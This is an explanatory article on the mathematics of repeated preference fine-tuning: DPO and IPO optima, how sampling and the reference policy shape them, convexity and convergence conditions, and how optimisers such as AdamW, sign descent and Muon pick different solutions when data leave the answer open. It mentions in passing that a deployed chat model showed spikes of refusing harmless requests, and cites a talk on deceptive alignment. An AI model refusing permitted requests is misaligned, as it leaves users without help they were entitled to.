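# Does repeated preference fine-tuning reach the same solution whatever the optimiser?

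## What does repeated preference fine-tuning do, and what would "the same solution" mean?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that comes after the model has learned to produce text. Developers collect two of the model's answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and adjust the model to give answers like the chosen one more often. They can then repeat this cycle, called a round, with answers from the adjusted model and new human judgements. A model in commercial use may go through a dozen or more rounds.

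Fine-tuning changes a model's weights (the numbers inside the network), and several numerical procedures can do this. Asking whether repeated rounds end at the same model under all of them raises three questions. Does a single best model exist? If so, does a given procedure reach it? To count as the same, must two models match in their weights, in their behaviour, or only in their score on some test?

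### One round

Considered only by its inputs and outputs, a language model is a rule, called the policy and written π(*y*|*x*), that assigns a probability to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual round of preference fine-tuning, which starts from a model that has learned to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The model produces two responses to each of a set of prompts, and a human labeller picks the better one. Each entry in the resulting dataset holds a prompt *x*, the preferred response *y_w* and the rejected response *y_l*, with *w* and *l* for "win" and "lose".

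People disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so a single choice is a noisy signal. The usual way to handle the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

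The sign ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

The developers can now train a reward model: a second network, *r_φ* with weights *φ*, whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then tune the policy to earn a high reward, with a brake on how far it may move:

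$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big(r_\phi(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *θ* stands for the policy's weights, and 𝔼 for the average over prompts from the dataset *D* and responses from the policy itself. The objective penalises the fine-tuned model for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is most often the SFT model from which the round began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. A larger penalty strength β keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and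 because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually does the maximising.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. The objective above has a closed-form optimum, and rearranging it expresses the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from another's. What remains is a margin, the amount by which the model has moved the preferred response ahead of the rejected one, relative to the reference policy:

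$$h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, saw a weakness in the Bradley–Terry assumption. If labellers choose one response over another every single time, only an infinite difference in reward can account for it, and the KL penalty then has no hold on the optimum whatever β is. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation or IPO, replaces the reward with the plain probability that a response beats one from the distribution that supplied the comparisons, a quantity that cannot exceed 1. For a single labelled pair the loss takes the form that *Preference Learning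 Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives, here with β for the penalty strength:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, *h* is about 1.39. The DPO loss has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.63, and it keeps falling as *h* increases. The IPO loss reaches zero at *h* = 5 and rises if *h* goes any higher. At *h* = 5, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are about 148 times what they were under the reference policy. So if the reference policy made the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair incorrectly. The optimum therefore depends on the reference policy as well as on the labellers' choices.

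### From one round to the next

After each round, the developers choose how to set up the next one. They can continue from the new weights or go back to an earlier checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model. They can keep the same reference policy or replace it with the new model. They can keep old comparisons in the dataset or replace them with new ones. Some numerical optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, which the developers can carry over or reset. Two teams could differ on all of these choices and both describe their work as iterative DPO.

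*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the IPO solution as an explicit function of the human preferences, the distribution that supplies the compared responses, and the reference policy. The last two are separate inputs, so a team that refreshes its samples but keeps its reference policy solves a different problem in the next round from a team that replaces both.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually full account of such a pipeline at Meta. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-made characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Work began in January 2024, with seven versions before the public launch that July and eight after it. The paper dates the end of the series to April 2025 in one place and September 2025 in another.

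In a typical cycle, the team filters the current version's conversations and selects a varied set of prompts. Annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they find them, and the team trains Bradley–Terry reward models on all the preference data gathered so far. The team then trains a new chat model, starting with SFT of Llama 3.1 70B (an open-weight Meta model), in part on responses that the reward model scored highly. Next come a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems and then reinforcement learning on responses that the model generates as it trains. The candidate that does best in evaluation goes to a seven-day A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get either the new version or the current one.

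So the data accumulate, but the weights seem to go back to Llama 3.1 70B each time. If so, earlier versions influence later ones mainly through data and reward models. The reference policy in the reinforcement learning stage is a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints, so it changes during training but trails some way behind the policy.

Nie and colleagues call the process "fundamentally stable and convergent" because spikes in bad behaviour, such as refusals of harmless requests, died down within a few versions. But this shows only that measured scores converged along one lineage, while staff corrected the annotation guidelines and the data mixture as they went. Testing whether the endpoint depends on the optimiser would require a second lineage trained with a different one.

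### What people mean by "the optimiser"

The word covers several things, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another. In its narrow sense, which is the sense used from here on, an optimiser is the numerical rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights. The gradient gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Three rules come up repeatedly:

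- SGD (stochastic gradient descent) computes the gradient on a small batch of data and moves every weight against it, in proportion to its size.
- AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so that weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts, and separately shrinks all weights a little at each step.
- Muon treats the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as a whole and evens it out, so that the update has about the same strength in every direction in which it acts.

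Theorists usually state policy-update rules in terms of response probabilities rather than weights. Policy gradient raises the probability of responses with above-average reward. Natural gradient does the same but measures step size by how much the distribution changes. Mirror descent, in its usual form, multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales. Extragradient takes a trial step and uses the gradient found there for the real step. A proof that mirror descent converges in this idealised setting does not establish what AdamW does to the billions of weights that produce the probabilities.

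The training method is the loss and the data procedure together, such as DPO, IPO, or PPO with a reward model. When practitioners report that one "algorithm" beat another, they have often changed the training method. Meta's team trained two models from the same checkpoint and data, one with online DPO and one with GRPO. Online DPO applies DPO to responses that the model generates during training, while GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses the reward scores of all of them. The GRPO model had a 1.52% advantage in engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly users engage at all. This comparison is between training methods, so it isn't evidence about how AdamW compares with Muon.

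Nie and colleagues also trained one checkpoint separately on prompts from the latest model's traffic and on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. Training on the newer prompts raised breadth by 1.6% and engagement depth, which measures how much the users who do engage use the product, by 10.6%. On these numbers, the source of the prompts mattered at least as much as the loss, so isolating the effect of an optimiser requires keeping both fixed.

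### Three ways to be the same

Two models of the same design with identical weights give identical probabilities to every response, and two models with identical probabilities have the same expected score. However, models with the same expected score can give different probabilities, and models that give the same probabilities can have different weights.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A toy model holds one number (a logit) for each response, exponentiates the three numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit cancels in the rescaling. Models with different weights can therefore behave identically. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues have to allow for this in their proof that IPO has a single optimum. The optimal policy is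 unique, but a whole line of logit settings produces it. Real networks have many more such redundancies. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged.

A third model, with logits 1, 2 and 0, mostly answers B where the others mostly answer A. If people like A and B equally and both more than C, with rewards 1, 1 and 0, all three models have an average reward of 0.91. They would tie on a leaderboard, but a user would usually get a different answer from the third model. That difference could matter a good deal if A is a cautious reply and B a blunt one.

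Requiring equal weights is mostly too strict to be interesting, and requiring equal scores is too loose, because models with the same score can behave differently. For most purposes, what matters is whether the models behave the same way on all prompts. This is also the hardest to check, since it includes prompts that nobody has tried.

### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. When path dependence is low, similar training runs end at much the same model regardless of what was learned first, so one can predict the result from the objective, the data and a general account of which solutions training favours. When it is high, chance differences early in training persist. A feature that forms early can fill a role that another feature would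 otherwise have filled, and predicting the final model requires knowing the training recipe in detail and following it step by step. The choice of optimiser is a narrower case, in which the objective and data are the same and only the path through training differs.

If path dependence is high, inspecting a model halfway through training reveals more about the finished model, and an early correction is more likely to last. But a second laboratory that copies a safe recipe with small changes may get a model that behaves differently. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low, and they allowed that the properties they had grouped under one name might not always occur together.

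In a talk from the same period, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gave evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he pointed to repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an early language model, on exactly the same data, which produced some models that generalised alike and others that generalised very differently. He also cited reinforcement learning runs that succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical settings. His evidence for low path dependence included "grokking", in which a small network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited work finding that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as that solution appears among randomly sampled weights that perform well. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

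In the comments under the post, one reader was confident that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because results replicate so well. Another offered to bet against this and described a toy network, 500 units wide, that draws a boundary between two classes of points. Adding an extra penalty on large weights for about the first 100 steps made the network settle on a different boundary, which it kept for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. He argued that even if fewer than one in a trillion random starting points led to a different outcome, a simple deliberate change could still send training somewhere else, and replication across random seeds cannot rule that out. The first reader agreed, but said he would not call the process path-dependent if the path makes no difference across the runs that training would ordinarily produce.

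The dispute is partly about wording, but it matters for optimisers. Switching from AdamW to Muon is closer to the nudge than to a new random seed, because it systematically changes every training step. A team that gets similar models from running its recipe with ten seeds has therefore learned little about what a different optimiser would produce. A third commenter suggested that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours. This matches the three-response example, where equal scores don't guarantee equal behaviour.

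Another commenter expected the path dependence that matters most for safety to arise where a model's behaviour influences its own training data. In repeated preference fine-tuning, it does so by design. Suppose that in round one the policy picks up a habit of opening with a compliment under one optimiser but not under another. In round two, both responses in nearly every pair from the model with the habit open with a compliment, so labellers can rarely choose a response without one.

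## When does one round have a single best answer?

Different optimisers will reliably end a round at the same policy only if the round has one best policy. With the feedback fixed, the round is a single optimisation problem, and the KL penalty gives it exactly one solution when the optimisation is over response probabilities directly. But developers adjust weights using a finite set of comparisons, so a unique solution requires several more conditions.

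### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take one prompt, and suppose that each possible response *y* already has a reward *r*(*y*). The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Now construct a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

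Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If one puts this in place of *r* in the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the closed form of π\*.

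The objective's strict concavity also shows that only one policy can be best. Average reward is linear in the response probabilities, so the curvature comes from the penalty, which gives the objective a second derivative in π(*y*) of −β/π(*y*). This is always negative, so the objective is strictly concave. If two different policies scored equally well, the policy midway between them would score higher, so neither could be best.

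The three-response example from the previous section, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, shows what the penalty contributes. Let β be 0.5 and let the reference policy favour A:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × exp(*r*/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 4.433 | 0.725 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 1.478 | 0.242 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.033 |

A and B have the same reward, so the optimum keeps their probabilities in the reference policy's ratio of three to one. A policy with the probabilities of A and B swapped would earn the same average reward, 0.967, but its penalty for departing from the reference policy would be much larger, so its total score would be 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the optimum.

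This depends on β being above zero. At β = 0, every way of dividing the probability between A and B is equally good. The reference policy must also give every response some probability. If it gives a response zero probability, the penalty for producing that response is infinite, and no reward can offset it.

### How the choice of comparisons enters

IPO has a closed form of the same kind. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* writes it with the inverse of the penalty strength, the aggressiveness η = 1/β. Let μ(*k*) be the probability that the data-collection procedure samples response *k*, and let *P*(*y* ≻ *k*) be the chance that people prefer *y* to *k*. Then

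$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, w_\mu(y)\big), \qquad w_\mu(y) = \sum_k \mu(k)\, P(y \succ k)$$

This is the earlier formula with the reward replaced by *w*, the average win rate against the sampled responses. Stated as a penalised objective, IPO has a unique optimum for any μ. The squared loss that developers minimise has the same unique optimum if μ has full support, meaning every response has some chance of entering a comparison. The proof treats responses as points and comparisons as links. If the links connect all the points, the loss fixes the logits up to a shared constant, which determines the policy. If labellers compared A only with B and C only with D, the loss would fix the odds within each pair, but not the odds of A against C.

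Even with full support, IPO's optimum depends on μ. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. If 80% of sampled responses are A and 10% each are B and C, the optimal odds of A over B are about 9.3 to 1. If 80% are C and 10% each are A and B, the odds fall to about 5.3 to 1, because A and B both usually beat C, so comparisons with C separate them less than comparisons with A do.

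DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often labellers see each pair, as long as the Bradley–Terry model holds, data are unlimited and the policy can take any form. At that optimum, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the sampled opponents, matches its real one. If real preferences follow Bradley–Terry, a model with the right reward differences predicts the correct win rate for every pair, so the averages match however often each pair is sampled.

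When preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, no set of rewards predicts every pair's win rate, and the optimum is a compromise that gives more weight to the pairs labellers see more often. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time, so A beats both of the others. If 80% of sampled responses are C and 10% each are A and B, B has an average win rate of 0.855 and A only 0.545, so IPO with a uniform reference policy ranks B first. If 80% are A and 10% each are B and C, A ranks first, by 0.510 to 0.505. DPO gives the same reversal for these preferences. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version for IPO. For any number of responses above two, there are consistent preferences under which the choice of sampling distribution μ can put the best response in any position except last. Each sampling distribution defines a problem with a single best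 policy, but two teams that sample differently are solving different problems. If sampling follows the model, the problem also changes from round to round.

### From probabilities to weights

Theorists often study weights through the log-linear policy, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It describes each response by a list of features ψ(*x*, *y*), multiplies them by the weights θ to get a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

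$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y')\big)}$$

The features stay fixed during training, which is the main difference from a real language model. In the DPO margin, the denominators for the preferred and the rejected response cancel. With *d* = ψ(*x*, *y_w*) − ψ(*x*, *y_l*) for the difference in features, the margin is

$$h_\theta = \theta^\top d \;-\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

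When the implicit reward in DPO is linear in the weights, DPO becomes a form of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this link to trace a DPO policy's shortfall to errors in the estimated weights.

The curvature of the loss along any direction *v* in weight space is

$$v^\top \nabla^2 L\, v \;=\; \beta^2 \cdot \underset{\text{comparisons}}{\mathrm{average}}\; \Big[\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big(1-\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big)\,(v^\top d)^2\Big]$$

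None of these factors can be negative, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is also a global one. For β above zero, the curvature along *v* is zero only if *v* is at right angles to the feature difference of every comparison. The loss is therefore strictly convex exactly when the feature differences span the whole weight space. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) lists strong convexity, which means the curvature never drops below some positive constant, among the properties that make log-linear policies tractable. The paper also notes that the DPO loss is non-convex in general for other policies.

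Suppose the features are length and formality, and in every recorded comparison the two responses are equally formal. The comparisons then determine the weight on length but not the weight on formality. Two models can therefore have the same loss on the data but behave quite differently on a prompt that allows both a formal and an informal answer. An undetermined weight is harmless if its feature has the same value for every response to a given prompt, because the weight then cancels in the probabilities and does not affect behaviour.

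The data must therefore cover the responses that the final policy might give, as well as those that labellers saw. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* makes this requirement explicit. DPO does not estimate its own uncertainty, so the paper's error bound for it depends on how well the data cover every policy in the class. This bound can be much looser than one that depends on coverage of a single policy.

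If the feature differences span the weight space, the loss has at most one minimum, but it may have none. When some weights rank every comparison correctly, scaling up the margins keeps lowering the loss, so no finite weights are optimal. DPO therefore has a unique solution only if the labels are noisy enough that every change of weights eventually makes some comparisons worse.

Adding a term to the loss can replace both conditions. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies log-linear DPO with the added term (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², where θ_ref holds the reference policy's weights. For any λ above zero, the term adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the loss has exactly one finite minimum whatever the data. In the example above, the weight on formality would stay at its reference value, a unique answer that comes from the developers' choice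 of term rather than from the labellers' preferences.

### Reaching the lowest loss

If the loss has one finite minimum, all optimisers that reach it end with the same weights. Whether a given optimiser gets there is a separate question, which theorists often settle with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition. A loss *L* with lowest value *L*\* satisfies it if, for some constant *c* above zero and at every setting of the weights,

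$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; c\,\big(L(\theta) - L^*\big)$$

The left side measures how steep the loss is, so the condition lets the slope approach zero only as the loss approaches its minimum. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most *K*, a gradient step of size 1/*K* lowers the loss by at least ‖∇*L*‖²/2*K*. Each step then removes at least a fraction *c*/*K* of the gap between the loss and its minimum, so the gap shrinks exponentially.

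The condition does not require the minimum to be a single point. For example, the two-weight loss (*a* + *b* − 1)² satisfies it with *c* = 4, and its minimum is the whole line *a* + *b* = 1. Gradient descent moves both weights equally, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 0) but at (1.5, −0.5) from (2, 0). A rule that moves *a* twice as fast as *b* goes from (0, 0) to (0.67, 0.33). All these endpoints have zero loss. In a preference model, they could behave differently wherever the comparisons did not determine the model's behaviour.

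Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, apply the PL condition to log-linear DPO. They analyse projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and, if the weights have left a ball of fixed radius around zero, moves them back to the nearest point inside. The analysis assumes that the two responses in each pair have different features. For *n* comparisons and a suitable step size, they claim that the weights θ_*t* after *t* steps satisfy

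$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((\theta_t - \theta^*)^\top d_i\big)^2 \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\Big)^t\right)$$

where θ\* is a minimiser of the loss. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the right side halves about every 69,000 steps if one leaves out the constants, which can slow the rate considerably when the ball is large.

The left side of the bound compares the two sets of weights only through the margins they give to recorded pairs, so in the formality example, two models with very different weights on formality are at distance zero. The bound therefore guarantees convergence to the lowest loss and to the right margins on the data, but not to a single set of weights. It covers gradient descent on the full dataset, but not AdamW or Muon.

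The exact rate is uncertain because Nika and colleagues ignore cancellation between comparisons when they show that the gradient is large enough. They add up the squared contributions of the individual comparisons, but these contributions cancel when labellers disagree, and cancel completely at a minimum inside the ball. A weaker result still holds because, on a bounded set of weights, the loss is a strongly convex function of the margins, which are linear in the weights. This is enough for a PL inequality when the minimum lies inside the ball, but the speed then depends on both the number of comparisons and how well they cover the direction they cover least.

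### When the policy cannot express the optimum

The argument that the optimal response probabilities are unique assumes that the model can produce any set of probabilities. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. At β = 0.2, the unrestricted optimum gives the short and long answers just under 50% each. If the policy is instead log-linear with length as its only feature, coded −1, 0 and 1, a positive weight favours the long answer and a negative weight the short one, so no weight can make both more likely than the medium one.

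The penalised objective now has two best policies, one that gives the short answer about 99% of the time and one that does the same with the long answer. The starting point or the optimiser could decide which one a run reaches. Because the policy class is too narrow, DPO no longer agrees with the penalised objective. On evenly sampled comparisons of the same three answers, DPO still has a single optimum, because its loss is convex in the weight, but the pulls towards short and long answers cancel and the policy keeps giving each answer one third of the time.

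According to Nika and colleagues, the log-linear policy class contains an optimal policy if the reference policy is also log-linear and the policy's features can reproduce every reward that the reward model's features can.

Offline methods such as DPO fit the policy directly to recorded comparisons, while online methods fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the policy on new responses that the reward model scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both have the same set of optima if rewards and policies match in a similar way. The proof assumes that the reward models and policies come from the same function class, in the sense that every reward function is the log-probability of some policy in the class and vice versa.

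The argument is short when there is no reference policy and a bonus for entropy, or randomness, replaces the KL penalty. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then the log-probability function of the policy that best fits them. Maximising that reward plus the entropy bonus gives back the same policy, so fitting a reward model first makes no difference. The version of the theorem with a reference policy sets β to 1 and requires the class to contain the best unrestricted policies. In the example with three lengths, the reward function that favours both extremes isn't the log-probability of any policy in the class, so the theorem doesn't apply.

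Both versions assume exact optimisation, and they equate the two methods' sets of optima without showing that there is only one optimum. If the comparisons don't determine how formal responses should be under DPO, they don't determine it under the online method either, so the two runs can still end at different policies.

In practice the two training methods perform differently. The same paper trained Pythia models (a family of small open models) to summarise posts, using the same loss, settings and starting checkpoint for both methods. GPT-4o compared the summaries with human-written ones. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model and the same number of gradient steps, offline DPO won 49.7% of the time and online DPO won 56.1%. A second pass of offline training raised the offline figure only to 52.2%. The paper argues that imperfect optimisation affected both methods equally. It favours the explanation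 that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can be learned from less data and narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. If that is right, the assumption of matching function classes fails in practice even when the reward model and the policy share an architecture.

### A better sampler changes the speed

Under Bradley–Terry, the choice of which responses to compare can leave the optimum alone and still have a large effect on how fast training gets there. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every response. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, exact gradients and a start at the reference policy. They track the error in each pair's reward difference,

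$$\delta(y,y') = r(y) - r(y') - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}$$

which is zero for all pairs exactly when the policy equals the closed-form optimum π\*.

If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, the error after *T* steps is at most 0.588^*T*. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error. Shi and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling converges no faster than this. Their alternative sampler draws some pairs uniformly. In the other pairs, one response comes from those whose probability the policy has raised most and the other from those it has lowered most. The error is then at most 0.611 to the power 2^*T* − 1. This is quadratic convergence, in which each step roughly squares the error. After five steps the bound is about 0.0000002,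 while the bound for uniform sampling takes 29 steps to get that low.

The improvement comes from the shape of the logistic function. DPO corrects a pair according to the error in its predicted win probability. The logistic curve flattens as reward differences grow, so the same error in reward gives a smaller correction when the pair's rewards are far apart. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing such pairs more often. Corrections are then proportional to the error in reward, and a step of the right size cancels the error except for a remainder that depends on the square of the error.

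Gradients in real training are noisy. Shi and colleagues prove that, if the noise is small enough, the typical error with the mixed sampler falls to within 14 times the noise level. Their proof covers a version of the sampler with an extra step that discards some extreme pairs. They have no such guarantee for uniform sampling. Because of the noise, two runs should agree only approximately, even with a unique target.

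Speed also matters because training stops after a limited number of steps. Shi and colleagues trained language models for three iterations on a safety dataset and used a fixed reward model to compare the results with the initial model. Ordinary DPO won 73.3% of test comparisons, DPO on the model's own samples 78.3%, and a practical version of the mixed sampler 80.7%. These gaps could mean that some runs were further from a common optimum when training stopped. But the models were not tabular, so the optimum may also have differed between samplers, and win rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

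## What does the optimiser decide when the feedback leaves the answer open?

A language model has far more weights than its developers have comparisons, so some setting of the weights can usually rank every recorded pair correctly. The DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, as the previous section explained, so training keeps pushing them further in some direction. The optimiser partly determines that direction, which affects how the model ranks responses that no labeller has compared.

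### Labels that nobody contradicts

Preference data are separable if some change *v* in the weights gives every recorded pair a positive margin. For a log-linear policy that starts at the reference policy, this means *v*·*d* > 0 for every pair's feature difference *d*. If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as pairs, some *v* gives every pair a margin of exactly 1. This holds for any labels, so even random labels are separable. The main obstacle to separability is contradictory labels, as when two labellers judge the same pair differently.

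When the data are separable, the penalty strength β does not affect the optimum, the weakness that led to IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a small sample can easily be separable by chance. Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time and the dataset holds three judgements of the pair. There is a 51% chance that all three favour the more popular response, in which case the best fit gives the other response zero probability at any β. With a single judgement per pair, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

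β still affects training in the log-linear case. If Δ is the change in weights from the reference policy, the loss depends on Δ only through the product βΔ. Gradient descent on βΔ follows the same equation at every β, except that the step size is multiplied by β². Doubling β therefore takes the weights through the same sequence of directions about four times as fast, with changes half as large at each point. It does not alter where the sequence leads.

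Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that methods with a separate reward model are less prone to this problem. Developers usually regularise the reward model, which leaves it slightly underfitted and keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty can then balance those rewards, so that the policy still gives the losing responses some probability. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

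### One comparison, two rankings

Suppose a log-linear policy has two features, length and formality. In the only training pair, the preferred response is 2 units longer and 1 unit more formal, so *d* = (2, 1). The gradient of the DPO loss is always a multiple of *d*, so gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1). Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount, so it moves the weights along (1, 1).

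The new pair in the table compares a response that is 1 unit longer with one that is 1.5 units more formal, a difference of (1, −1.5). Training stops when the margin on the training pair reaches 3.

| Optimiser | Change in weights | Margin on training pair | Margin on new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.2, 0.6) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.5 |

The two models have the same loss, but relative to the reference policy, gradient descent has raised the odds of the longer response by 35%, while sign descent has lowered them by 39%. More training would widen the gap, because it makes both changes larger without altering their direction.

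The labeller's choice does not show whether length or formality mattered, so both models fit the data. Their disagreement also depends on the units in which the model represents each feature, which nobody chooses deliberately in a neural network. If one unit of length were half as big, the training pair would be (4, 1) and the new pair (2, −1.5), and both optimisers would produce a model that favours the longer response.

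Adding a second training pair with difference (2, 0.9) makes the loss strictly convex, because the feature differences now span the weight space, but the loss still has no finite minimum. The weights eventually point along (2, 0.9) under gradient descent and along (1, 1) under sign descent, so the two methods still give different answers for the new pair.

Disagreement among labellers can lead different optimisers to the same solution. Suppose that several labellers judge both training pairs and one in four contradicts the majority on each pair. The best fit gives each pair a margin of log 3/β, which only the weight change (0.55/β, 0) achieves. Every optimiser that minimises the loss must therefore reach this weight change, which makes the model favour the longer response.

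### Which margin each optimiser maximises

In these examples, each optimiser tends towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of weight change, but the measure of size depends on the optimiser. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the max norm is the largest absolute value of any weight. For a training pair of (2, 1), the best direction is (2, 1) under the L2 norm and (1, 1) under the max norm.

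Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result for gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size. On any separable dataset, from any starting point, the weights after *t* steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; w^\top d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i$$

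The remainder ρ grows much more slowly than log *t*, so the direction of *w* approaches that of *ŵ*, the solution with the largest L2 margin. This happens because a pair's contribution to the gradient falls roughly exponentially as its margin grows. Late in training, almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, called support vectors, and further steps mainly raise those margins. The initial weights don't affect the direction *w* approaches, because the weights grow without limit.

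Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove similar results for linear classifiers whose weights form a matrix. Their results cover spectral descent, an idealised Muon that evens out the gradient matrix exactly. It maximises the margin under the spectral norm, which is the most a matrix can stretch any unit vector. The rates below omit constants and show how fast the shortfall from the maximum margin shrinks.

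| Optimiser | Norm | Step size | Shortfall after *t* steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 | fixed | 1/log *t* |
| Sign descent | max | falls as *t*^(−1/2) | log *t*/*t*^(1/2) |
| Adam without a stability constant | max | falls as *t*^(−2/3) | log *t*/*t*^(1/3) |
| Spectral descent | spectral | falls as *t*^(−1/2) | log *t*/*t*^(1/2) |

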